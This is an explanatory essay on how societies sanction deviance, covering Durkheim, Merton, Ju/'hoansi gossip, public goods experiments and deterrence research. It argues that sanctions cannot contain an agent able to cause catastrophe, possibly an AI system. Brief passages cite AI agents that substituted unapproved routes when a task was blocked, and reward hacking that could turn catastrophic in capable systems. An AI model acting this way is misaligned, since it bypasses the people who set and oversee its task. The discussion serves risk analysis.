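# How societies deal with deviance, and why one agent able to cause catastrophe is a different problem

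## Deviance, sanctions and the argument in outline

In sociology, deviance is behaviour that departs from a group's rules. All societies have some deviance, and they respond to it with frowns, gossip, withdrawal of help, lawsuits, fines, banishment, imprisonment and, in some places, execution. These responses don't eliminate deviance, but societies tolerate what remains, largely because a single offender can usually do only limited harm. According to an argument about catastrophic risk, and lately about artificial intelligence (AI), these responses fail against an agent whose first serious offence could cause irreparable harm, and highly capable AI systems may be such agents.

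### Four terms

Deviant behaviour need not be criminal or harmful. Someone who takes a phone call in the quiet carriage of a train is breaking a rule the other passengers hold, though the call is legal and does little harm. *A Criminology of Machines*, by the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli (2025), distinguishes deviant acts from unlawful ones, which break a codified rule such as a contract or a privacy regulation, and from criminal ones, which fall under the criminal law. Two AI agents that collude to distort prices in an online marketplace, without breaking any explicit law, would be deviant but not unlawful or criminal.

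A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent because it broke a rule. The stares that the caller gets, a fine and a death sentence are all sanctions.

A misaligned agent is an agent, human or artificial, whose aims or conduct conflict with what the people around it accept. A cashier who would steal from the till if the camera were off is misaligned, even if that cashier has never stolen anything. An honest traveller who misreads a ticket and boards the wrong train breaks a rule without being misaligned. The cashier is the more important case here, because the argument concerns agents whose aims may be bad while their record is still clean. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a milder example involving AI, a slightly offensive joke that might be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant.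 They prefer to call the joke inappropriate to its context rather than misaligned, because they doubt that there is one set of human values to align with. The definition above covers both descriptions.

Catastrophic reach is the ability of one agent, acting once, to do more harm than its society can absorb or repair. It depends on the size and toughness of the society as well as on the strength of the agent. On a small wooden boat far from shore, any passenger with a hammer and a few unwatched minutes could sink the boat and kill everyone aboard, but the same passenger could do nothing comparable to a society on land.

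The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies harms by severity and scope. Bostrom calls a harm endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Either kind can affect one person, a local group or all of humankind. A world war with conventional weapons would be endurable for the species but terminal for many of the peoples caught in it. Bostrom reserves the term "existential risk" for harm that is both global and terminal. Catastrophic reach is broader, because the society that cannot recover may be a boat, a town or a civilization.

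### Why every society has deviance, and sometimes needs it

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1895), in *The Rules of Sociological Method*, argued that crime is a normal feature of social life. It occurs in every type of society, and in France, according to the statistics he had, it had risen by nearly 300 per cent since the start of the nineteenth century. His argument does not depend on these figures. He defines a crime as an act that offends strong sentiments a community shares. Eliminating crime would require every member to feel those sentiments with the same force, and people differ too much in their inheritance and surroundings for that. Even if they did all feel them equally, sentiments strong enough to stop every theft and assault would also make people far more sensitive to small faults, which they would start to treat as crimes. In a cloister of saints, a lapse that an outsider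 would hardly notice would cause the scandal that an ordinary offence causes elsewhere.

Durkheim went further and called crime useful, because a community whose sentiments were rigid enough to suppress all deviance could not change them when circumstances changed. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, but his offence, independence of thought, helped prepare a morality that Athens needed. Medieval heretics likewise helped prepare the way for later freedom of thought. Durkheim compared crime to pain, which nobody likes but the body needs, and dismissed as "childish" the charge that he was trying to justify it. He still considered an unusually high crime rate a sickness.

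Durkheim measured crime as a rate, the number of offences a year relative to the size of the population, and held that each type of society has a level it should not exceed. The idea of a tolerable level makes sense only if a society can survive many offences.

Even if some deviance is inevitable, some places have more of it than others. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1938) looked for the explanation in the gap between the goals a culture holds up to everyone and the means it approves for reaching them. A person can respond to these goals and means in five ways.

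| Adaptation | Shared goals | Approved means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | accepts | accepts |
| Innovation | accepts | drops |
| Ritualism | drops | accepts |
| Retreatism | drops | drops |
| Rebellion | replaces with new ones | replaces with new ones |

Conformity is the most common response in every society, and Merton thought a society could not last without that. Innovation is the response most relevant to crime. Innovators want what everyone else wants but use forbidden means to get it, as when a poker player deals himself four aces. Merton's larger example was a Chicago district whose residents had absorbed the American stress on wealth but could find almost no legal work except manual labour, which was badly paid and stigmatised. Organised vice paid far better. Merton argued that poverty has this effect only when legal routes to success are blocked and the same standard of success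 applies to everybody. He therefore expected a weaker link between crime and poverty in south-eastern Europe than in the United States. The five labels describe what people do in particular situations, so a scrupulous accountant may still cheat at cards.

Later readers have complained that Merton ran two theories together. *Anomie and Strain* (2003) separates the theory that norms weaken when a society stresses goals and means unequally from the theory that people turn to illegitimate means when they cannot get at legitimate ones. Only the second theory applies much to an individual agent, and that agent may not even need to be human. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, use it to describe several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents found the approved route to a task blocked and substituted one of their own. They borrow only the structure of the theory (a goal, a blocked route,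 a substitute) and make no claim about frustration or any other state of mind. They also treat innovation as morally neutral at the moment it occurs. An agent that meets a locked door might pick the lock, or might stop and report the problem.

In *Outsiders* (1963), Howard S. Becker argued that groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, and that deviance is not a quality of the act itself. In his words, "The deviant is one to whom that label has successfully been applied." He cited a case from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, in which a youth on the Trobriand Islands had an affair with a cousin, against the rules of the clan. People knew and gossiped but did nothing. Then a rival accused the youth in front of the whole community, and the next day he killed himself. His conduct had not changed between the gossip and the accusation. Becker also cited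 studies of juvenile delinquency in which police and courts took boys from middle-class areas less far through the legal process than boys from slums for the same offence. People who break a rule can therefore avoid being labelled deviant, while others can be labelled without having broken it.

Becker considered a definition close to this one of deviance as rule-breaking, and found it incomplete because it hides whose rule counts. People belong to many groups, and may break one group's rules by keeping another's. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore name the audience in each case: the user who set the task, the developer whose policy governs the model, or the outsider whose systems the agent touched. For the worst harms, it seems easier to agree on the rule but harder to agree on who might break it. Nearly everyone aboard the boat would agree that nobody may make a hole in the hull, but they might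 disagree badly about which passenger looks likely to do it.

### The jobs a sanction can do

Durkheim argued that if crime is not a disease, punishment cannot be its cure and must have some other function. Legislators have since written their own lists of the purposes of sentencing. Under the Sentencing Act 2020, a court in England and Wales that sentences an adult must generally have regard to five purposes: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to those affected by the offence. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes* gives a similar list for the Australian state of Victoria, with denunciation in place of reparation.

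We can set aside punishment for its own sake. Some retributivists, whose views the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* surveys, think that offenders simply deserve to suffer. That may be right, but it doesn't explain how a society protects itself. The other purposes of punishment come down to four functions.

A sanction can deter an agent from offending by making it expect a penalty. It can discourage an offender from a second offence (specific deterrence) or somebody else from a first (general deterrence). Deterrence is the only one of the four jobs that can prevent a first offence, and it works only if the agent expects the penalty and would mind it.

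A society can also remove the offender, which criminologists call incapacitation. A thief in a cell cannot rob the same shop again, whether or not the thief fears prison. Employers similarly dismiss dishonest agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists dismissal, legal penalties and informal sanctions, such as damage to reputation, as the main ways of enforcing an agent's duties, and finds all of them very difficult to apply to AI agents.

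A sanction can compensate the victim, but only if the offender, or the offender's insurer or employer, can pay. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) makes this point in *From Slaves to Synths?* about proposals to treat AI systems as legal persons liable for the damage they cause. A judgment against an AI system that owns nothing, he argues, is an empty formality.

A sanction can also teach the offender that the rule is serious, or lead them to accept the reasons for it. Other people can learn from it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, some recent theorists treat punishment as a form of communication. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* likewise finds that sentencing has a social and communicative function, so a harsh sentence that people see as perfunctory may be received less well than a milder one.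 Victims also learn to protect themselves, as when a householder buys a better lock after a burglary.

None of these jobs requires everybody to share the same values. Leibo and colleagues emphasize that a society can work while many of its members only behave as if they agreed with its rules, out of self-interest, habit or fear of the consequences. The cashier who wants to steal from the till may work honestly for forty years under a camera. On this view, sanctions are a fairly successful way of living with misaligned agents.

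### The argument

The argument against relying on them in every case runs as follows.

1. A sanction works after an offence, or through an agent's fear of what will follow one.
2. Sanctions therefore need four conditions:
   - a society that survives the offence;
   - an offender whom others can catch and overpower;
   - an offender who cares about the penalty;
   - harm small enough to bear.
3. An agent with catastrophic reach can violate all four.
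4. Others must therefore stop such an agent before it acts.
5. Some AI systems may become such agents.

If all five are true, then people must stop those AI systems in advance too, and cannot count on punishing them afterwards.

A shoplifter meets every condition in the second premise. The shop opens again the next day, a guard can hold the thief, the thief would rather not pay a fine, and the loss is only a little stock. If the thief gets away, the shop bears that loss. But if the passenger with the hammer sinks the boat, nobody is left to punish the passenger, collect damages or learn anything. A threat made beforehand helps only if the passenger expects someone to survive and carry it out, and a passenger content to drown with the rest has no reason to fear it.

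Surviving a harm and being able to bear it are separate conditions. A town may survive the collapse of a dam that ruined half of it, and still have a court and a jail. But no penalty it could impose would make up for the loss, and whatever it learned would not be worth the damage.

Catastrophic reach bears directly on those two conditions because the term means the ability to cause severe and irreparable harm. Whether others can overpower the agent, and whether it cares about penalties, depends on further facts about its strength and aims, which is why the word "can" appears in premise 3. Premise 4 also rests on the unstated assumption that the harm is too great to risk. It calls for prevention in advance, meaning measures that stop a harmful act before it takes effect. On the boat, that might be a lock on the toolbox.

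Bostrom made much of this argument in a 2002 paper. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and hostile neighbours by trial and error, but with existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He worried that the institutions and moral norms that grew out of the older dangers might not be reliable against the new ones. He later developed this worry into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns technologies that would by default bring down civilization.

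The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that society's protections against crime developed as defences against humans, and that it is unclear how well they would hold against stronger forms of intelligence. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a related doubt about law, which also developed to govern humans and their organisations. Even an AI agent that obeyed the law might produce bad outcomes because of its speed and scale.

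*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives more formal support to premise 5. The paper is about reward hacking, in which an AI system pursues a badly specified objective and produces results that its designers did not want. Most known examples are benign, and designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to bring about catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour under the same conditions is safe. If real systems meet those conditions, a flaw in the objective that causes only minor problems in a weak system could become disastrous as the system grows more capable.

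Some who take the danger seriously still expect sanctions to do much to contain it. Leibo and colleagues think the main risk is that any single agent or coalition gains overwhelming power, and they propose stronger institutions, monitoring and sanctions spread over many centres of authority to counter it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned superintelligence would obey the law where the threat of a sanction was credible.

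To test the premises, we have to examine each response separately, from disapproval through the threat of punishment to banishment and prison, and find out which of the four conditions it needs. We can then compare those conditions with what a single catastrophic act would do to a society and with what AI systems can do and seem to respond to. The argument for prevention also depends on whether law, trade or rival powers could restrain an agent able to cause catastrophe instead, and on what would be lost by stopping it in advance.

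## Disapproval, lost cooperation and penalties that rise by steps

Most people who break a rule never face a police officer or a judge over it. Instead, other people complain, laugh or gossip, and if that changes nothing, they may stop sharing with the offender, trading with them or inviting them round. A small group without courts may have to rely almost entirely on these informal sanctions.

### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

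The anthropologist Polly Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, counted how often people criticised others for breaking norms. The Ju/'hoansi live in north-west Botswana and north-east Namibia, and in the mid-1970s they still got at least 90 per cent of their food by hunting and gathering. Wiessner used her field notes on 308 conversations from 1974 and 1996–97, in camps and villages of 20 to 40 people. Of these conversations, 171 (56 per cent) included such criticism and only 22 included any praise.

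Of the 171 cases, 22 per cent involved only joking, mocking or mimicry, 41 per cent were open but fairly mild complaints, 35 per cent were harsh criticism, and 2 per cent combined criticism with violence. Wiessner chose gatherings of more than three people rather than sampling at random, and she left out talk among people who were drunk, so the figures probably understate the violence.

Talk hurt partly because of what might follow. People who had made a harsh complaint were unlikely to share food with its target until their anger cooled, and sometimes part of a camp threatened to leave. As *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* points out, disapproval need not leave the offender worse off by itself, but it can still deter because it warns of heavier sanctions. When two Ju/'hoan men kept acting like big shots, people joked about it at first, then criticized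 them harshly over the following days. People refused to share meat with one of the men, and he went away for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other man slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat to everybody.

People also held back from criticising. A group criticised the target in 128 of the cases, but everyone present joined in only 43 times. Some kept quiet because they disagreed or were loyal to a relative, and others because they wanted the target to have enough support to stay comfortably in the camp. Even a poor hunter might look after children, know useful things or have valuable friends elsewhere, and a camp of 30 people could not easily replace anyone.

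This criticism had modest results. In 39 per cent of cases the target heard the message but made no visible response, and Wiessner estimates that only a third of those complaints changed anything later. In another 13 per cent the target took some corrective action or considered it. Criticism from a group got a visible response much more often than criticism from one person. The Ju/'hoansi seldom criticised people who were regularly lazy or stingy. Those people instead had low standing, with fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners.

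### The value of future cooperation

People who lose partners are worse off, even if nobody means it as a punishment. Game theorists use games that the same players repeat to study when that loss is large enough to keep people honest.

In the public goods game in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to every player, whether or not they contributed, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens but the person who contributed the token gets back only 0.4. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

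In a single round, cheating pays. But suppose that the same four people play again and again, with no known last round, and that once anybody cheats, the others never contribute again. Cooperation can then hold if

G < L × δ / (1 − δ)

Here G is the one-time gain from cheating, and L is what the cheat loses in each later round because the others have stopped cooperating. The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a token due next round. It is low for players who are impatient or who doubt that there will be a next round. A loss of L in the next round counts as δL today, the same loss one round later counts as δ²L, and so on forever. The right-hand side is the sum of that series.

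In this game G is 44 − 32 = 12, and L is 32 − 20 = 12. If δ is 0.9, the future cooperation at stake is worth 12 × 9 = 108 tokens, far more than the 12 gained by cheating. If δ is 0.4, it is worth only 8 tokens, so cheating is the better choice. With these payoffs cooperation needs a δ above 0.5.

The others do not have to withhold cooperation forever to deter cheating. At a δ of 0.9, a cheat loses 12 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 20.5 tokens, from two rounds without cooperation, which is still more than the gain from cheating. The loss from one round is 10.8 tokens, so a cheat who expected only one would come out slightly ahead.

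None of this works unless others find out who cheated. Gossip helps them find out, and it also raises L because people who were never cheated can refuse to deal with the offender too. *The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes experiments that alternated a public goods game with rounds in which one player could help another at some cost. Players were much less willing to help anyone who had just failed to contribute, and contributions rose as a result.

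Shame may be worse for an offender than the material loss. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, argues that shunning causes shame, and that the shame is greater when the people shunning the offender visibly give something up to do so. We can count lost esteem as part of L in the inequality, but that part is zero for an agent indifferent to contempt.

### Paying to punish

In a group, withdrawing cooperation is a clumsy way to punish one person. If three honest players stop contributing because of the fourth, they also give up their own 32 tokens a round. Cooperation can also collapse when nobody means to punish anyone. In an example from Fehr and Fischbacher, players who expect the others to contribute 80 per cent of their tokens contribute about 50 per cent. They then see that the average is lower than they had hoped, expect 50 per cent next time, and give about 30.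 In anonymous games repeated for ten rounds, contributions typically fall to a low level, even though many players are willing to cooperate if others do.

A penalty aimed at the cheat avoids some of this damage. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested one in an experiment published in 2002. Their players formed groups of four and played six rounds without punishment and six with it. In the rounds with punishment, each player saw what the others had contributed and could then pay one unit of money to take three from any of them. The experimenters regrouped the players after each round so that no two met twice. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish?*, reports that contributions without punishment started at slightly over half of what players had and then fell. With punishment, they started near 60 per cent and climbed quickly to almost 100 per cent.

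The inequality cannot explain this result, because players who will never meet again have no future cooperation to lose. Some players were evidently willing to pay to punish a stranger, even though only other people would benefit if the stranger behaved better afterwards. Potential cheats seem to have expected such punishment. However, Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in those without, because each fine left both sides poorer. A group would gain overall only once most players cooperated and the threat of a fine was enough by itself.

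People would also rather leave punishment to somebody else. Sigmund describes how those who contribute but never punish do slightly better than those who do both, so they can spread through a population until too few punishers remain to restrain cheats. Small societies seem to limit the problem by sharing the burden. Any Ju/'hoan adult could criticise any other, and others often joined in. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* cites field research that also found people coordinate punishment to make it less burdensome. It also cites critics who argue that third parties in real small-scale societies rarely punish at a loss to themselves. If they are right, the laboratory results may exaggerate how readily people accept such losses to punish on behalf of others.

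Players don't always punish the right people, either. Herrmann and his co-authors ran their game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. As in the 2002 experiment, one token spent on punishment removed three from its target. In every city some players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less people contributed, and the relationship was very close (a rank correlation of −0.90). On average, students in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens, and students in Athens contributed 5.7. In five of the cities, the chance to punish made no significant difference to cooperation.

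Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment, since players punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next. Such punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions and good formal institutions support each other, which suggests that neither can simply replace the other. All the players were undergraduates of similar age and class, so the results can't be used to rank whole nations.

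Even a group that agrees on whom to punish may be enforcing a bad rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the game in which contributions made the group poorer, and the chance to punish led players to contribute more anyway.

### Starting with a mild penalty

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists graduated sanctions among the features that the lasting ones shared. Users, or officials who answered to them, imposed penalties that started small and rose with repeated or more serious offences.

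A mild first penalty makes sense when people are unsure what they have seen, because a joke at an innocent person's expense does much less harm than a boycott. A farmer who takes water out of turn may be a thief or may have misread the rota, and the neighbours cannot tell which from one incident. If it happens again after a warning, they have better evidence. The Ju/'hoansi said they hesitated to join in one person's complaint against a relative because they "do not know their hearts". They also judged that 6 per cent of the criticisms Wiessner recorded came from pure jealousy.

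In the public goods game with a δ of 0.9, ending cooperation for good costs each player 108 tokens, while suspending it for two rounds costs about 20.5. Either penalty is enough to deter a deliberate cheat who would gain 12 tokens. If the offence was a mistake, the permanent penalty wastes about five times as many tokens for everyone in the group.

Starting with a mild penalty also keeps the offender in the group, where they can keep contributing and still have something to lose. A person abandoned by everyone has little reason to behave better. Singh and Garfield (2022) found that penalties among the Mentawai, a people of western Indonesia, serve more to restore cooperation between two parties than to enforce norms. Threatening a penalty can also make people cooperate less. Elster describes an experiment in which one player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second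 player chose how much to send back. In one version, the sender could announce in advance a fine for sending back too little. Recipients returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but didn't, and the least when the sender threatened one.

Penalties can also rise with the size of an offence. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that players punished free riders more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard, even though no official had told the players to do so.

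Graduated sanctions let some offenders profit from a first offence. The cheat who expects to lose only one round of cooperation gains 12 tokens and loses 10.8. The other players bear a small loss, but they learn something about the cheat and can respond more severely next time. That is usually a worthwhile trade-off for water theft or stinginess with meat.

### Where the mechanism breaks

If an agent does not need the group, L is zero, and no amount of patience will make the inequality hold. In 1974 some influential Ju/'hoansi took their followers to summer territories and signalled that visitors were unwelcome. Relatives who had stayed behind criticised them severely and recited genealogies to prove that they had rights to the same land. One group came back briefly and invited others to join it. The other stayed away. People shared less with each other afterwards and the tension lasted for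 years, but nobody imposed any further sanction. Both groups did return to the main settlement for the dry season, and an agent that never had to return would have had even less reason to heed the criticism.

People may also stop imposing sanctions because the offender has become too dangerous. Wiessner reports an enormous rise in Ju/'hoan homicide between 1993 and 2003, a time of rapid change and newly available alcohol, while offenders "walked away with few consequences". The old methods had worked by keeping the burden on punishers low, and that burden was now more than people would bear. Government-supported councils of traditional leaders began to take over some of the work. Wiessner doubts that the informal methods would have been enough in a larger society whose members moved around less.

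The inequality also fails if a single act gains the agent more than all its future cooperation is worth. With a δ of 0.9, that future was worth 108 tokens in the game above, so a player who could take 150 by cheating once would cheat, even after years of perfect behaviour. The cashier who leaves the till alone for forty years might still steal a sum large enough to retire on. A good record under small temptations is therefore weak evidence of how someone will act under a large one. The inequality fails at the end of a relationship too, because δ drops to zero once a player knows there will be no next round. Sigmund explains that this is why experimenters usually don't tell players when a repeated game will end.

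Graduated sanctions also work only if the first offence is small enough for the group to survive, so that it can begin with a joke and move on to harsh words if the offender persists. The inequality doesn't capture this, because it includes only the offender's gain and loss, not the harm to everyone else. Camps could live with criticism that often changed nothing, since failure usually meant some missing meat or another quarrel. The same failure rate would be intolerable if any one failure could kill everybody.

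A passenger who could sink the boat may not want to. Passengers who need the boat would lose all future cooperation by sinking it, even if nobody punished them, and that is enough to deter most people. But it won't deter a passenger who has a private lifeboat, or prevent one from breaking the hull by mistake, and mistakes were a large part of the case for starting with mild penalties.

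## The threat of punishment and its upper limit

A state can punish even people who do not need their neighbours' cooperation. An embezzler who plans to leave town may not mind losing friends there, but would still mind going to prison. A legislature can also choose how heavy a penalty to threaten, while a group that stops cooperating with an offender takes away only the benefits of its cooperation. It might therefore seem that a state could deter any offence by threatening a heavy enough penalty.

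### Becker's rule

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that a punishment must always outweigh the profit of the offence, in a passage that the Minnesota House Research Department's *Deterrence Theory in Criminal Justice Policy* quotes. That would be enough if courts convicted every offender. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, added the chance of conviction. (The sociologist who wrote *Outsiders* was a different Becker.)

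Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to the person. Let G be the gain from the offence, F the penalty in money and p the chance of conviction. The offender ends up with G − F if convicted and with G otherwise, so the expected utility is

p × U(G − F) + (1 − p) × U(G)

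A risk-neutral person values a 50 per cent chance of $200 exactly as much as $100 for certain. For such a person the utility of a sum is just the sum itself, and the expression becomes

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF

If the honest alternative brings in nothing extra, a risk-neutral person therefore offends when

G > p × F

Suppose a clerk could gain $10,000 by fraud, with a 30 per cent chance of conviction and a fine of $50,000. The expected fine is 0.3 × $50,000, or $15,000. The clerk would therefore lose $5,000 on average, and so stays honest. If the chance of conviction fell below 20 per cent, the expected fine would be less than $10,000 and the fraud would pay.

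Becker also expressed prison terms in money, by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they put on their lost freedom. The same term therefore costs someone more if they could earn well outside prison. He thought that criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs, and that a theory of crime does not need special concepts such as anomie.

A 3 per cent chance of a $500,000 fine has the same expected cost as the clerk's 30 per cent chance of a $50,000 fine, but the state would spend less on police and judges. Becker showed that if offenders were risk neutral, society would lose least by pushing the chance of conviction towards zero and raising the penalty to match. English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did tend to convict few offenders and punish them severely. But with a one-in-a-thousand chance of conviction,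 deterring the clerk's fraud would take a fine of more than $10 million, which few clerks could pay.

### Certainty and severity

Real offenders do not seem to treat the chance of punishment and its severity as interchangeable. The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence* and found that a greater police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening sentences that are already long has at most a modest effect. He concluded that studies of the death penalty give no useful information about whether it deters. In a later essay, also called *Deterrence*, he stated the main finding more precisely, writing that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the legal consequences.

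Some of the best evidence on severity comes from Florida, where offenders face much harsher courts from the age of 18. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, found that the odds of offending fell by only about 2 per cent at that age (measured on a logarithmic scale), and they could rule out a fall of 11 per cent or more. They estimate that making sentences 10 per cent longer would reduce young people's offending by at most 1.3 per cent. A survey that Nagin describes suggests that young people do notice such changes in punishment. Young men who reached the age of majority raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

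An Italian study found a much larger effect. It followed prisoners released with the rest of their sentences suspended, and each 10 per cent increase in the sentence they risked was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer convictions. However, Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the study, notes that prisoners with less suspended time had already spent longer in overcrowded prisons. That may have made them more likely to reoffend, in which case the figure overstates deterrence.

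Nagin finds much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime. In a study of US cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10 per cent more police reduces crime by about 5 per cent, with each crime weighted by its cost. Nagin describes a randomised experiment in Minneapolis that roughly doubled patrols at some of the city's worst addresses and street corners, where calls about crime then fell by 6 to 13 per cent. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, rose less. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Florida and Italy, because they cover different offenders and because police also prevent some crime by locking people up.

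Recent reviews mostly agree that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Chalfin and McCrary, in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Tyler (2025) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. Van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, in *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025), are more cautious. They list 13 ways punishment might affect crime, eight of which would increase it, and find the evidence on many of them mixed.

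It is less clear why certainty should matter more. In Becker's model it implies that offenders like risk, since someone who likes risk would rather face a small chance of a huge fine than a large chance of a small one. Nagin points to the informal sanctions that follow an arrest, since friends, relatives and employers may turn against someone whatever the court does later. Impatience could also explain it. Someone who values each year a tenth less than the one before (a δ of 0.9) counts a ten-year sentence as about 6.5 years and a twenty-year sentence as about 8.8. Doubling the chance of conviction would double the threat to them, but doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty would add only about a third.

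Severity still matters to some extent, because being caught deters nobody if nothing unpleasant follows. In another experiment that Nagin describes, people with unpaid court fines became much more likely to pay when the alternative was a short but almost certain jail term. Nagin thinks the later years of a sentence add little to the deterrent effect of the first months.

He also thinks police deter crime mainly by being present where it might happen, and much less by catching people afterwards. An officer on a street corner poses a threat of punishment, but also works much like a lock on a door, by making a robbery look hopeless.

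Repetition also raises the chance of capture. If an offender has a 10 per cent chance of conviction for each offence, the chance of at least one conviction over 20 offences is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums. He thought that the state's extra effort after a large crime and victims' greater precautions around large sums would partly offset this incentive. Even so, someone who plans a single act does not face the near-certain punishment that a habitual burglar faces in the long run.

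### Why the worst penalty must be kept for the worst crime

If the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker has no legal reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler used these examples to explain marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a worse offence more heavily than a lesser one.

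If the clerk has a 30 per cent chance of being convicted, a flat $50,000 fine for any fraud costs the clerk $15,000 on average. That deters a fraud worth $10,000, but a fraud worth $100,000 would still leave the clerk $85,000 ahead on average. Deterring the larger fraud would require a fine of more than about $333,000.

California's "three strikes" law offers some evidence that offenders notice such differences. The law greatly increased sentences for repeat offenders, to 25 years or more for a third strike, and narrowed the gap between the penalties for violent and non-violent crimes. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, compared people who had committed the same crimes in different orders, because the order could determine whether the law applied to them. She estimates that the law reduced participation in crime by 20 per cent among people eligible for a second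 strike and by 28 per cent among those eligible for a third. But among those eligible for a third strike, the probability of committing violent crimes rose by 9 percentage points. Some offenders also moved their activities to neighbouring states with milder laws.

The 28 per cent fall shows that severe penalties can deter, even if each extra year adds little. Nagin cites another study of the same law, which estimated that it reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent. That study also found that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have. The Sentencing Council for England and Wales found no robust evidence that making sentences harsher increases deterrence.

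Legislators can preserve marginal deterrence by reserving the heaviest penalties for the worst crimes, but there is a limit to how heavy a penalty can be. A murderer who already faces the maximum sentence risks no further punishment by killing a witness. Likewise, a person choosing between killing ten people and killing ten million faces the same maximum penalty either way.

### What an offender has to lose

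A court can take a person's wealth, liberty and life. Some rulers have added torture, which makes the threat worse but still limited. Suppose an offender would consider losing everything a court could take as bad as losing $20 million. With a 30 per cent chance of conviction, no penalty could deter an offence worth more than $6 million to that person. If conviction were certain, the limit would rise only to $20 million.

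Punishment has an upper limit and the harm a crime does to other people has none, but the offender doesn't weigh that harm at all. A decent chance of life in prison would be more than enough to deter someone who stood to gain $10,000 by poisoning a city's reservoir, so the threat of punishment can work even when the potential harm is great. It fails against people who want the outcome more than they want anything a court could take from them, as some zealots do. It also fails, probably more often, against people who don't want to cause harm but would have to give something up to prevent it.

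The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this second kind of failure in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm a court holds it liable for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, since either would take everything they own.

Let x be what an injurer spends on care, r(x) the resulting risk of an accident, H the harm and A the injurer's assets. Society does best when the total of care and expected harm,

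x + r(x) × H

is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any accident, but who owns less than H, instead minimises

x + r(x) × A

and so spends too little on care. In Shavell's model an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all, and one with more assets takes more.

Consider a company with $1 million in assets whose work carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A $2 million precaution would remove the risk. It is worth $100 million to society (1 per cent of $10 billion), fifty times its cost, but only $10,000 to the company (1 per cent of $1 million), because the company can lose no more than its assets. The company could not afford the precaution, but that is not the main problem, because it would refuse even one that cost $20,000. If victims had only an even chance of tracing the damage to the company, it would pay no more than $5,000.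 Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, recommend distinguishing injurers who escape detection from injurers who cannot pay, because the same name had often been used for both.

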